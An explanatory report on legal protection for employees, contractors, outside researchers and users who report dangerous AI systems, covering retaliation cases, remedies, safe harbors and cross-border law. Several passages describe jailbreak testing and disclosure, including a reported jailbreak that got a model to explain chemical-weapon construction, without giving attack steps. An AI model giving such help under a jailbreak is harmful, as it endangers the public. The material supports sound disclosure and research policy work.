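In September 2026 a fired government worker who had exposed a faulty AI tool won an appeal, but the court did not decide whether the government had retaliated. Santiago (2026) describes the dispute in *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool*. The man joined the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) in October 2020 to help shorten the wait for disability benefits. The VA expected the tool to cut three to five days from each decision. He tested it, found that it made wrong predictions, and told his supervisor in March 2021. In a larger analysis of 716,000 claims, he found that the tool slowed them by five days on average, and by nine weeks in complicated cases.

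He published a blog post about the problems in April, with the VA's approval. The agency then put a repackaged version into use without changing the underlying classifier, and in May he complained to the chief technology officer. In July the VA withdrew the tool because it probably didn't reduce waiting times. The day before, the chief technology officer had recommended ending the man's contract. The VA removed him on July 7, when his performance rating was "Fully Successful".

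He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears civil servants' employment cases. The board dismissed the appeal for lack of jurisdiction, meaning it thought his allegations didn't qualify for a hearing. On September 22, 2026, the Federal Circuit reversed the dismissal. It held that he had made detailed allegations of gross mismanagement, one of the subjects federal employees are protected for reporting. One judge added that the ruling should not discourage the VA from experimenting with ways to clear its backlog.

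At this stage the court asks whether the worker would have a case if his allegations were true. He still has to prove that his warnings contributed to his removal, and the VA can try to prove that it would have let him go anyway. The timing helps him, as does the fact that the official he had complained to recommended his removal. But the VA could point out that it had approved his blog post, or say that his job lost its purpose once the tool was gone. Santiago's opening line, "The VA fired him", is accurate, but the court has not decided why.

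The VA worker waited more than five years just to learn that the board had to consider his case. A worker who gets past this stage can still lose. *Case Report September 5 2025* (MSPB, 2025) summarizes another employee's case, in which the Federal Circuit accepted that the agency had proved by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the protected disclosures.

### How often workers win

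OSHA publishes the outcomes of retaliation complaints under more than 20 federal laws. Its table counts determinations, so a complaint filed in one year may be counted in the next.

| Fiscal year | Determinations | Found for the worker | Settled | Dismissed | Withdrawn | Moved to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2018** | 2,964 | 44 (1.5%) | 695 (23%) | 1,637 (55%) | 528 (18%) | 60 (2%) |
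| **2019** | 3,130 | 26 (0.8%) | 731 (23%) | 1,791 (57%) | 517 (17%) | 65 (2%) |
| **2020** | 3,199 | 41 (1.3%) | 817 (26%) | 1,777 (56%) | 505 (16%) | 59 (2%) |
| **2021** | 3,156 | 39 (1.2%) | 746 (24%) | 1,805 (57%) | 504 (16%) | 62 (2%) |
| **2022** | 2,905 | 30 (1.0%) | 713 (25%) | 1,644 (57%) | 481 (17%) | 37 (1%) |
| **2023** | 3,649 | 23 (0.6%) | 868 (24%) | 2,154 (59%) | 562 (15%) | 42 (1%) |

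Over the six years, OSHA found for the worker in 203 of 19,003 determinations, or about 1%. Adding settlements, which OSHA counts as positive outcomes, raises the share to 25%. In 2023, settlements and withdrawals together made up 39% of determinations, but the figures don't show what those workers received. The share of workers who did well that year could therefore be anywhere from under 1% to about 40%, depending on how many of them were satisfied with the result.

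Settlements and withdrawals are hard to interpret. A settlement can be a large payment from an employer that expects to lose, or a small one from an employer that wants to avoid legal bills. A worker may withdraw a claim after finding a better job, running out of money or making a private deal. Employers have the most reason to settle the strongest claims, and OSHA doesn't decide claims that settle. The success rate among decided cases can therefore be low even if many workers had good claims.

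Some strong cases also leave OSHA for the courts. OSHA calls cases that move to court "kick-outs", according to Safety News Alert. They made up 2% of all determinations over the six years, but 11% of those under Sarbanes-Oxley (89 of 803). OSHA found for the worker in nine Sarbanes-Oxley cases in that time. A case like Murray's would appear in these figures as a kick-out, and the jury's verdict wouldn't appear.

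The totals also reflect factories and building sites more than technology companies. Nearly three quarters of the 2023 determinations came under the workplace safety law, which has a stricter test and gives workers no right to sue. According to JD Supra, a budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would leave OSHA handling only these claims, with 76 staff, about two thirds of its current whistleblower team. As of March 2026, the federal data catalog's entry for OSHA still pointed to the 2023 figures. Those figures predate SB 53 and would not include claims under it anyway, because it is a state law.

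Reliable success rates are even harder to find outside the United States. In 2021 the International Bar Association and the Government Accountability Project published a study of court decisions under national whistleblower laws and found few or no public decisions in many of the countries. That could mean employers obey the law, that they settle, or that workers don't think a claim is worth bringing. The EU directive provides for governments to submit statistics on the reports that authorities receive and the investigations that follow, but not on how many retaliation claims succeed. An engineer in Paris or Berlin would therefore learn more about the chances of winning from a local employment lawyer than from any European average.

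### What a win is worth

Murray's jury awarded him $903,300, less than a third of the $3 million or more he had wanted, according to American Banker's *UBS ordered to pay $903,000 for firing mortgage market analyst*. The award was $653,300 for lost wages and $250,000 for non-financial harm. The court also awarded him about $1.77 million for legal fees and costs, according to the law firm Miller Nash. After the verdict, the judge urged both sides to settle and warned them about appeals and a possible retrial.

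The Second Circuit's 2025 ruling meant that UBS no longer had to pay either sum (Insurance Journal, 2025). In February 2026 the trial judge ordered a full retrial (Law360, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC et al*, 2026), and three weeks later the two sides settled (Bloomberg Law, *UBS Settles With Ex-Strategist Who Claimed to Be Whistleblower*, 2026). In the 14 years since his dismissal, Murray had won before a jury and in the Supreme Court but had not secured a final judgment.

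His legal bill was almost twice his damages. A lawyer working for a third of the award would have earned about $300,000 for work the court valued at nearly six times as much. Few lawyers would accept that, so workers need a rule that makes a losing employer pay their fees. SB 53 lets courts order this. The lawyer still takes a risk, because the employer pays nothing if the worker loses.

Getting the job back can be worth more to a worker than money, but it is worth much less after several years, when the worker's team may have gone and the old manager may still be there. Interim relief, a temporary order while the case continues, avoids this problem. SB 53 lets an employee seek such an order by showing reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. The court must also consider whether the retaliation will frighten other employees into silence, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order.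 The EU directive requires access to interim relief but leaves the details to national law. In Britain, a dismissed worker has only seven days to apply.

Interim relief could be decisive for someone on a work visa. An engineer on an H-1B, the usual US visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing the job to find another sponsor, change immigration status or leave the country.

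For many AI workers, the largest loss is unvested equity, the shares they would have earned by staying. Dismissal normally cancels those shares automatically, so a company doesn't need a clause like the one OpenAI used to threaten shares that people had already earned.

Suppose the engineer earns $300,000 a year and has $4 million in unvested shares, vesting in equal parts at the end of each of the next four years. The company fires the engineer, who six months later finds a job with the same salary but no shares. The engineer wins in court three years after the dismissal, and the share price hasn't changed.

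| What the court orders | Value to the engineer |
|---|---|
| Back pay only | $150,000 |
| Double back pay, as under the Dodd-Frank Act | $300,000 |
| Back pay and the shares that would have vested by then | $3.15 million |
| The same, plus reinstatement with the original vesting schedule | $3.15 million, and another $1 million after a further year |

Back pay alone would cover less than 4% of what the engineer lost by being dismissed. The company might even profit from the dismissal. If it paid the back pay, a legal bill as large as Murray's and a $10,000 state penalty, it would spend about $1.93 million, plus its own lawyers' fees, but keep shares worth $4 million. LawAI considers the $10,000 penalty far too small to deter a large developer. The penalty is 0.002% of $500 million, the annual revenue at which SB 53 treats a developer as large.

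The engineer would have a reasonable argument for the shares. Sarbanes-Oxley entitles workers to whatever relief makes them whole, and the EU directive requires full compensation. SB 53 doesn't mention equity, so a California court would have to decide. The company could reply that the engineer might have left anyway. If the engineer had an 80% chance of staying through each year, the expected value of the four batches of shares would be about $2.36 million rather than $4 million. The parties would also argue about the share price, which can change a lot in three years, and about any shares the engineer received from a new employer. A law that listed lost equity as damages would at least settle whether the engineer can claim for it.

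Many employment contracts require workers to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Arbitration can be much faster than Murray's case was, but there is no jury and little chance of appeal, and the public may never learn what happened. Sarbanes-Oxley and the EU directive both stop employers from requiring arbitration before a dispute arises. SB 53 doesn't address arbitration, and federal law generally makes courts enforce arbitration agreements, so a California AI company could probably keep many of these claims out of court. Any success rate based on court judgments would then leave out those claims.

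### Claims without merit

Employers worry that these rules protect people who deserved to be fired. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work could warn a regulator the day before and then call the dismissal retaliation. UBS argued to the Supreme Court that without a requirement of retaliatory intent, innocent employers would be liable for legitimate decisions. The justices answered that an employer is not liable if it would have treated an otherwise identical employee who had made no report the same way. They acknowledged that this test protects employers less than some others do, but said that Congress had chosen it.

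A company with dated records of the employee's poor work should usually be able to meet that test. A young company that manages people through conversations and chat messages may not. It could lose even if its reasons were honest, because a judge who finds its account merely probable must still rule against it. Legislators accept this risk because the employer controls the evidence and can keep better records.

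Workers' protections also have limits. Under SB 53, a temporary order doesn't stop a company from disciplining or firing them for unrelated conduct. The EU directive requires penalties for people who knowingly report false information, and compensation for anyone harmed as a result. People who make an honest mistake aren't penalized. The directive also gives anyone accused in a report the right to be heard and to see their file, and keeps their identity confidential during an investigation.

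OSHA's high dismissal rate suggests that complaints are hard to win, but it doesn't show how many were baseless. OSHA may dismiss a claim because the worker missed the deadline or couldn't find evidence linking the employer's action to the report. Employers have to pay to defend against even baseless claims, and SB 53 allows fee awards only to workers who win. Letting employers recover their fees whenever they won would discourage weak claims, but it would also deter workers with good claims who couldn't risk a bill like Murray's. A narrower rule could make workers pay the employer's fees only when a court found that they had knowingly lied.

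## What protects contractors, outside researchers and users?

Trevor Murray could sue UBS because UBS employed him. Many people who might report a dangerous AI model don't work for the company that built it. A contractor's employer may be an outsourcing firm, an outside researcher may have no agreement with the AI company beyond its terms of service, and a user is a customer. The AI company can still end their work, close their accounts or take them to court, and employment law covers little of this.

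### When the client isn't the employer

AI companies pay other firms for much of the human work behind their models, such as labeling data, moderating content and rating a model's answers. Suppose a rater in Nairobi who works for one of these firms tells a regulator that an AI company's model explains how to sabotage a water supply. The AI company can retaliate without firing anyone, by asking the firm to take the rater off the project or by letting the contract expire. The two companies can then truthfully say that the firm has run out of work and that the AI company never employed the rater.

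The AI company had a motive to retaliate but no employment contract with the rater, and the firm that held the contract may never have heard of the report. To win a retaliation claim, the rater would therefore have to connect the two companies. The AI company's other suppliers may also blacklist the rater, who might never learn why. People who find work through an online platform can lose it even faster. In March 2024 Remotasks, a labeling platform owned by the US company Scale AI, stopped operating in Kenya, and workers there lost access to their accounts with little warning.

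The most informative court cases also come from Kenya, although they concern people who moderated Facebook posts. The outsourcing firm Sama dismissed Daniel Motaung, a moderator in Nairobi, in 2019 after he organized colleagues to demand better pay and conditions. In 2022 he sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, but in February 2023 a judge refused to remove the company from the case.

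By then Sama had decided to give up content moderation and lay off about 260 people. More than 180 moderators sued Sama, Meta and Majorel, the firm that was taking over the work. They said that the layoffs were unlawful and that Majorel had blacklisted former Sama staff. In June 2023 a judge provisionally found that Meta was their real employer, because it supplied the work and the digital workspace, and temporarily blocked the layoffs. Settlement talks failed that October. In September 2024, more than two years after Motaung sued, Kenya's Court of Appeal allowed both cases against Meta to proceed. The courts had not yet decided whether anyone had blacklisted the moderators.

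Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators who had worked for outside firms and, in many cases, had developed post-traumatic stress. A client can therefore have to pay for harm to people it says it doesn't employ. But a settlement sets no legal precedent, and the moderators sued over trauma, not retaliation.

The case closest to a hazard report is that of Ed Stackhouse, who rated answers from Google's chatbot Bard for a contractor called Appen. In May 2023 he wrote to Congress that raters had so little time for each task that the chatbot could become dangerous. Within weeks Appen dismissed him and several other raters who had campaigned for better working conditions. Appen cited business conditions, and the raters' union complained to the National Labor Relations Board. In 2025, during a dispute over pay and conditions, another Google contractor, GlobalLogic,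 laid off more than 200 people who had been evaluating Google's AI. Google told WIRED that these people worked for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors.

US labor law protects employees who act together over their working conditions, so it could protect raters who complain about rushed reviews. It is much less likely to protect a rater who warns only about what the chatbot might do to the public, and it doesn't cover the self-employed.

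### Which contractors does the law cover?

The EU's Whistleblower Directive deals with this problem most directly, because it covers the self-employed and suppliers' staff as well as employees. It forbids retaliation such as blacklisting people or canceling a contract for goods or services early. A freelance tester in Lyon could therefore challenge a canceled contract even though she isn't an employee. The content of her report would still have to qualify under the directive or under French law, which covers a broader range of reports.

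Early drafts of California's SB 53 covered contractors too. Lawmakers removed them between September 2 and 5, 2025, according to the San Francisco Public Press, and a bill analysis from the California Legislature lists the removal among the final changes. The newspaper also reports that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that more people would use the protections unfairly if too many had them, and that AI companies were worried about their trade secrets.

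Contractors pose a particular risk to trade secrets because they may work for two rival companies in the same year. But SB 53 doesn't protect anyone who passes secrets to a competitor, and covering contractors wouldn't have changed that. As the newspaper points out, US laws on aviation, motor vehicles and railroads protect contractors who report hazards.

A contractor in California might still persuade a court that they are an employee. LawAI thinks this could work for someone who works full-time for a single company on a long-term contract. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's note for employers, points to the state's broad definitions of "employee" and joint employer liability, which can make two companies responsible for the same worker. It suggests that AI developers may want to check that their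 contractors follow the law as well. Cautious companies might do so, but raters can't rely on it.

New York's law protects only contractors who are self-employed and have no employees, and their reports must concern the employer's own practices. A freelancer working directly for an AI company fits this well, but a rater at an outsourcing firm would be reporting on the practices of the firm's client, so the firm could argue that the law doesn't apply.

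Federal procurement law covers employees of contractors and subcontractors, as well as people who provide personal services under contract. They can complain to the agency's inspector general, and the agency can order the contractor to reinstate them. The agency has leverage because it is the contractor's customer, much as the International Finance Corporation has leverage over companies it finances. But a firm that tests a commercial chatbot for an AI company isn't a federal subcontractor just because the AI company also sells to the Pentagon.

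Congress has come close to widening this law. The Senate passed one version in April 2026, according to GovInfo's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025* (2026), and another, S. 4631, on May 21. The text of S. 4631, reproduced by congress.wiki (2026), would make several changes that matter for AI:

- It protects contractors and subcontractors themselves as well as their employees, so a self-employed tester on a federal project could qualify.
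- It lists "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" separately from contract violations and doesn't say that the danger must relate to a contract.
- It protects people who refuse an order to break a law related to the contract.
- It says that no agreement can waive these rights, including one that requires arbitration before a dispute arises.
- It says that federal officials have no authority to ask a contractor to retaliate.

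The House unanimously passed its own version on July 20, as the National Whistleblower Center (2026) announced. FEDmanager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* makes this sound final, but the two chambers still had to agree on one text, and the House version left out contractors who work for intelligence agencies. The House scheduled an amended S. 4631 for November 30, according to Newsroom America's *House Returns Week of November 30 With Whistleblower, Transplant and Affordability Bills* (2026). That day it postponed the bill after a member objected that too few members were present, as Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026) reported. Such an objection usually delays a vote by days, but bills that haven't passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 have to start again.

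| | Contractors covered | Main gap for an AI tester |
|---|---|---|
| **EU directive** | Self-employed people and suppliers' staff | The report must usually concern a breach of EU law |
| **SB 53** | None, unless a court treats them as employees | Leaves out most raters and outside testers |
| **New York** | Self-employed people without employees | The danger must come from the employer's own practices |
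| **Federal procurement law** | Employees of federal contractors and subcontractors | May not reach work on commercial products |
| **S. 4631** | Adds contractors and subcontractors themselves | Not yet law, and still requires a federal contract or grant |
| **Grassley's bill** | Independent contractors | Not yet law, and a danger counts only if the response was poor |
| **Great American AI Act draft** | Independent contractors | Not yet law, and may not cover lawful dangers |

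Sayidali and colleagues note that the last two proposals would also keep companies from forcing these disputes into arbitration. This matters to contractors, who rarely have the bargaining power to remove an arbitration clause from their contracts.

The government itself can also punish a contractor. *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says* (Will, 2026) describes an executive order of November 20 that requires federal contractors to tell the White House when Congress asks them for information and to follow its instructions on what to withhold. Agencies may cancel the contracts of companies that don't comply or bar those companies from future contracts. If a committee asked an AI company with a federal contract about a dangerous test, the company could lose that contract for answering in full. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George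 Washington University, called the order "clearly unconstitutional". She added that whistleblower law protects people who disclose misconduct to Congress, but doesn't protect a company from losing its contract for complying with an oversight request.

S. 4631 might change part of this because it would protect the contractor itself. A company that voluntarily gave Congress evidence of a serious danger could argue that canceling its contract was a reprisal. Its argument would be weaker if it had only answered a committee's routine questions.

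### How a company can punish an outside researcher

To find out whether a model will help someone build a weapon, a researcher has to ask it for help, which usually violates the company's terms of service. Researchers also look for jailbreaks, or ways to get past a model's safeguards. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that the leading companies' terms prohibited tests for most of the sensitive flaws. To their knowledge, public-interest researchers had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney.

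The paper describes in detail the case of an artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem." He repeatedly lost his account without warning, and the lost subscriptions soon cost him hundreds of dollars. Most of the other researchers stayed anonymous. The paper relies on informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues, so it shows that companies suspended researchers but not how often. As the authors acknowledge, it also leaves out people who were too worried to do the research at all. A suspension can also hurt a researcher's other projects if they depend on the same model.

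The company could also sue under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows lawsuits over unauthorized access to a computer. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to use a system don't break this law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. A researcher with a valid account who types a forbidden question therefore has a good defense, though the defense is weaker for someone who opens a new account under another name after a ban.

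Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around technical measures that protect copyrighted works, and a company might argue that its model's safeguards are such measures. Researchers asked for an exemption for AI testing. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against it, partly because it thought their difficulties came from the companies' terms of service rather than from Section 1201. That reasoning may help a researcher whom a company sues, but there is still no exemption.

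The company could also sue for breach of contract, since the researcher agreed to the terms. Lawsuits against AI safety researchers seem to be much rarer than suspensions. Most of the legal actions against researchers mentioned in Longpre and Kapoor's paper come from software security and social media. Its main AI example is OpenAI's claim, as the defendant in a copyright lawsuit, that the New York Times had hacked ChatGPT to gather evidence for the case.

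A subpoena can cause trouble for someone who isn't being sued. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized it, as part of its litigation with Elon Musk. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of one of them, Encode, said that OpenAI had asked for his private communications with California legislators and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. Companies in a lawsuit may request relevant documents, and a judge can narrow a request that goes too far. But a small nonprofit has to pay a lawyer to object, and if the objection fails, an insider who spoke to it in confidence may be exposed.

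Employment statutes give outside researchers very little protection. According to LawAI, SB 53 doesn't protect firms that evaluate models, either when they make a report or when they take part in a government investigation.

### What safe harbors promise

The main threats come from the company's own terms, so the company can remove many of these threats with a promise. Longpre and colleagues proposed two such promises, one of which is a legal safe harbor. Under it, the company agrees not to sue anyone who tests in good faith and follows its published rules. It treats the testing as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes no claim under Section 1201 and waives the terms that would forbid the research. If someone else sues the researcher, the company states publicly that the research was done in good faith.

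A technical safe harbor protects researchers' accounts. The company makes reasonable efforts not to suspend researchers, lets them appeal through a transparent process and restores accounts it closed by mistake. The paper suggests that universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance, so that the company can't favor its friends. Researchers would have to avoid disrupting systems, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across other people's data, they would have to stop testing and delete their copies.

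The most important condition is that the company must not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic both kept the final decision for themselves. Researchers whose findings embarrass the company have the greatest need for protection, but they can rely least on a promise that lets the company decide.

Companies have moved some way toward these proposals. After seeing an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety, though the paper describes the wording as somewhat ambiguous. OpenAI says it values "the input of hackers acting in good faith". HackerOne (2026), which runs programs that pay outsiders to find security flaws, has published a standard safe harbor for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue, to grant limited exemptions from their terms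 and to support researchers if others bring claims. For disputes about good faith under HackerOne's older framework for security research, its *Safe Harbor* tells companies and researchers to look to common practice in the field.

The AI version is voluntary and covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. A researcher who tests an AI assistant built into another company's shopping site might therefore need permission from both companies.

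Other promises still depend heavily on the subject of the report. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) compared the companies' reporting channels. In August 2026, anyone could report a jailbreak that got Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers could publish once they had agreed on timing with Anthropic, and they could warn other companies. But for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic and OpenAI required researchers to join a program and sign an agreement that could silence them indefinitely. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programs.

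These agreements serve a good purpose, since a working jailbreak for weapons research can do great harm if someone posts it online. But Anthropic's agreement covers even flaws the company has already fixed. Neither company's agreement clearly lets a researcher warn another AI company whose model has the same weakness, and both seem to require the company's consent before a researcher tells a government. A US court might refuse to enforce such a contract against someone who reported a crime, but a jailbreak that works on a lawful product usually isn't evidence of a crime. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the agreements to explicitly allow disclosure to governments and other affected companies, which would put little burden on the AI companies.

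In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a jailbreak that worked on a wide range of harmful requests. He included redacted evidence that the model would explain how to build a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Nobody retaliated against him, but a researcher who gets no answer may be tempted to post the next jailbreak publicly.

### What software security does differently

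Security researchers used to face similar threats, and their field developed a procedure called coordinated disclosure. A researcher reports a flaw privately to the software's maker, or to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done this work since 1988. The coordinator identifies other companies whose software has the same flaw and warns them. Everyone keeps the flaw private for a limited period while the companies fix it. The coordinator then publishes an advisory, so no single company can suppress the finding.

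Some governments also protect the researchers. Since 2023 Belgian law has shielded people who look for security flaws without the owner's permission, as long as they intend no harm, do no more than necessary, report promptly to the owner and the national cybersecurity center, and don't publish without the center's consent. Portugal added a similar exemption to its cybercrime law in December 2025. Dutch prosecutors have a policy of generally not charging researchers who act responsibly.

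In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would no longer seek charges against good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to CyberScoop. This policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it. It also defines good-faith research as work on security flaws, so it fits a tester who shows that a model can steal passwords better than one who shows that it encourages suicide.

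Coordinated disclosure is very useful for the many jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, because a coordinator can warn all of those companies. But jailbreaks may be harder to fix than software holes, which a single patch can often close, because a model may have many related weaknesses. Google prefers to take reports through buttons in its products and says that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They also found that Google's buttons gave them no way to describe a jailbreak method, which Google would need to know about even if it is right about how long a fix takes.

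*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and another group of colleagues, proposed a similar system for AI. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) describes the system's three parts: a standard report form, legal and technical safe harbors, and a center to share reports among companies and track their responses.

The same group has since built part of it. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first examined 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports: Anthropic's form on HackerOne, CERT's and the AI Incident Database's. Many researchers didn't know the companies' channels existed. The forms had between seven and 53 fields, so a researcher who found a flaw in four companies' models might have to fill in four quite different forms.

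FLARE-AI is a tool that lets users and researchers write one report and choose who receives it. They can also download the report without sending it anywhere or giving a name, and the system doesn't store a copy. Only a few organizations had agreed to receive reports when *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced the release in July. The tool makes reporting easier, but it can't stop a company from closing someone's account because their report describes a test the company forbids, and its designers still call safe harbors essential.

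### Do safe harbors protect malicious users?

Companies worry that a safe harbor for researchers would make their terms of service harder to enforce and give criminals an excuse. A criminal who asks a model for help with a bomb, for example, could claim to be a researcher.

Longpre and colleagues argue that a safe harbor should depend on what people do, which a court or reviewer can examine afterward. Someone who reported the flaw promptly, kept the details private and harmed nobody can show this with dated records, which a criminal usually can't do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly proposes that researchers must follow disclosed rules, avoid misusing sensitive information, break no other laws and demonstrate that they met these conditions. HackerOne's framework for security research excludes anyone who tests in order to commit extortion.

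This defense of the legal safe harbor is convincing. The risk of a breach-of-contract lawsuit won't do much to deter a criminal planning to build a bomb, so the company gives up little by promising not to sue honest researchers. The technical safe harbor is riskier because closing an account can stop someone from getting more answers, and a review six weeks later can't undo the answers they already have.

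How the company decides which accounts to restore therefore matters. Suppose it suspends 10,000 accounts for attempted jailbreaks, and 200 of them belong to good-faith researchers. All 200 say they were doing research, but so do 980 of the others. If the company believed everyone, 83% of the restored accounts would belong to people who weren't researchers. If reviewers asked for evidence and approved 90% of the researchers and 5% of the 980, they would restore 180 accounts correctly and 49 wrongly, so about one in five restorations would be a mistake. That may be acceptable for tests of biased or offensive answers, but probably not for tests involving biological weapons, where it makes more sense to approve people in advance and supervise their access.

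A company can't exempt researchers from criminal law. A researcher who tests whether an image generator will produce child sexual abuse material may commit a crime if it does, and sending the image as evidence may be another crime. FLARE-AI screens for such material at the start and directs people to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the report. Only a government can create a legal exception, and in November 2025 the UK government proposed one that would let authorized AI developers and child-safety groups test whether models can produce this material.

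### What a user can rely on

Whistleblower statutes protect people who learn of a problem through their work. The EU directive may therefore protect a nurse in Germany who discovers that her hospital's diagnostic AI gives dangerous advice, if her report meets the directive's other conditions. A patient who discovers the same fault at home has no such protection. The AI company can't threaten the patient's job, but it could close the patient's account or sue for defamation over a public complaint.

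Truth is a defense to defamation in the United States and Britain, so it helps a user to have saved the conversation, with the date and model version. A transcript makes "The chatbot told me to stop taking my insulin" easy to defend, but it can't prove "The company knows its chatbot is killing diabetics," which is a claim about what executives know. American law also protects opinions, and a company that counts as a public figure must show that the user knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. In England, a company must show that the statement caused or is likely to cause it serious financial loss.

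These defenses are less useful to someone who can't afford to reach a trial. A strategic lawsuit against public participation (SLAPP) aims to silence a critic through the cost of defending against it. California lets the defendant ask a judge to strike out such a claim, usually within 60 days of receiving it. The defendant must first show that the claim arises from speech on a public issue. The company must then show that it will probably win, and it usually can't demand the defendant's documents until the judge decides. If the company fails, it pays the defendant's legal fees.

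This procedure has protected outside researchers. In 2023 X, the social media company, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published reports about hate speech on the platform. X mainly claimed that the center had breached its terms of service by collecting posts with automated software. In March 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the suit and found that X was trying to punish the center for its speech. X appealed. An AI company that sued a critic for using prompts that its terms forbid could face the same objection, at least in California.

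Most US states have some kind of anti-SLAPP law, but there is no federal one, and federal courts disagree about whether to apply the state laws. The EU's anti-SLAPP directive, which member states had to put into national law by May 2026, lets courts dismiss clearly unfounded claims early and make the claimant pay the costs, but it covers only civil cases with a cross-border element. Britain's anti-SLAPP rules cover only speech about economic crime, so they wouldn't normally protect someone who reports a dangerous chatbot.

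The US Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids standard contract terms, including those in terms of service, that forbid or penalize honest reviews of a product. A user who describes a model's dangerous answer in a post could argue that the post is a review. The user would have a harder time if the company closed their account for asking a question its terms forbid, rather than for the post. The terms probably allow that, and the company's real reason may be as hard to prove as an employer's reason for dismissing someone.

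A user whose account is suspended may be able to appeal. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies they examined (OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney). The EU's Digital Services Act requires services that host users' content to give reasons when they suspend an account, and requires online platforms to offer an appeal, but chatbots don't clearly fit either category. European data protection law gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, which should normally include their conversations. A user who didn't save the transcript before the company closed the account could use that right to recover the evidence.

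## Which country's protection applies when a report crosses borders?

Suppose a Californian company sells a chatbot in Europe, and the chatbot explains how to sabotage a city's water supply when asked in a certain way. Three people report it. An engineer in the company's London office saw this happen in internal tests. A labeler in Nairobi, who works for an outsourcing firm, rated some of the answers. A user in Berlin got one in an ordinary conversation. All three are outside California, where the company and most of the evidence are.

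Each of them needs answers to four separate questions:

- Which country's law governs the person's job or contract?
- Which court will hear a claim if somebody retaliates?
- Which authorities can receive the report, and does the law protect people who go to them?
- Whose secrecy or criminal law might the reporter break?

These questions are easy to confuse. The EU's AI Office accepts reports from Nairobi, but EU law may not protect the labeler's job. A court in Luxembourg might hear a Kenyan worker's claim and decide it under Kenyan law. The engineer might have a strong claim in London and still face a trade secret lawsuit in California.

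Which authority receives a report also affects whether anyone deals with the danger. whistleblowerprotection.eu's *Why cross-border coherence matters*, a campaign page, describes a whistleblower's warning about eggs on sale in several countries. The authorities who received it opened a fraud investigation but didn't consider the health risks, and the page argues that food safety regulators in the other countries should have been told too.

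### American protection mostly stops at the border

Christopher Garvey was a lawyer for Morgan Stanley, first in Tokyo and then in Hong Kong. Between late 2014 and early 2016 he told his superiors in New York that colleagues might be breaking US securities law. He says the bank responded by cutting his pay and advising him to find another job. He resigned and complained to the US Labor Department under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

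Garvey lost because of where he worked. *Garvey v. Administrative Review Board* (D.C. Circuit, 2022) explains that American courts presume a federal statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicated otherwise. The court found no such indication in the act's ban on retaliation, so it asked whether the case was really a domestic one, which depends on the statute's focus. Garvey argued that the focus was preventing fraud and that the fraud he reported affected American markets. The court decided that the focus was the employment relationship. Garvey worked only in Asia under a contract governed by Hong Kong law, and a trip to New York to help with the bank's internal investigation did not change the outcome.

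Garvey also claimed that Morgan Stanley had threatened his American lawyers with disciplinary action until they dropped him. The judges held that the statute didn't cover this, even if it were true, because he had already left the bank.

The London engineer's position is closer to that of Tayo Daramola, a Canadian who worked remotely for Oracle Canada. He managed a project for universities in Texas, Utah and Washington, came to believe that Oracle was committing fraud, and told the company and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). He then resigned and sued in California. He argued that his use of Oracle's American servers made the case domestic, according to SHRM's *Whistleblower Protections Unavailable Outside US*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected this argument in 2024. His American duties were "incidental to his foreign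 employment", as quoted in Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Oracle Whistleblower Suit*. He had also sued under California's general whistleblower statute, but the court upheld the dismissal of the whole lawsuit, according to Proskauer's *Daramola v. Oracle Am., Inc* (2024).

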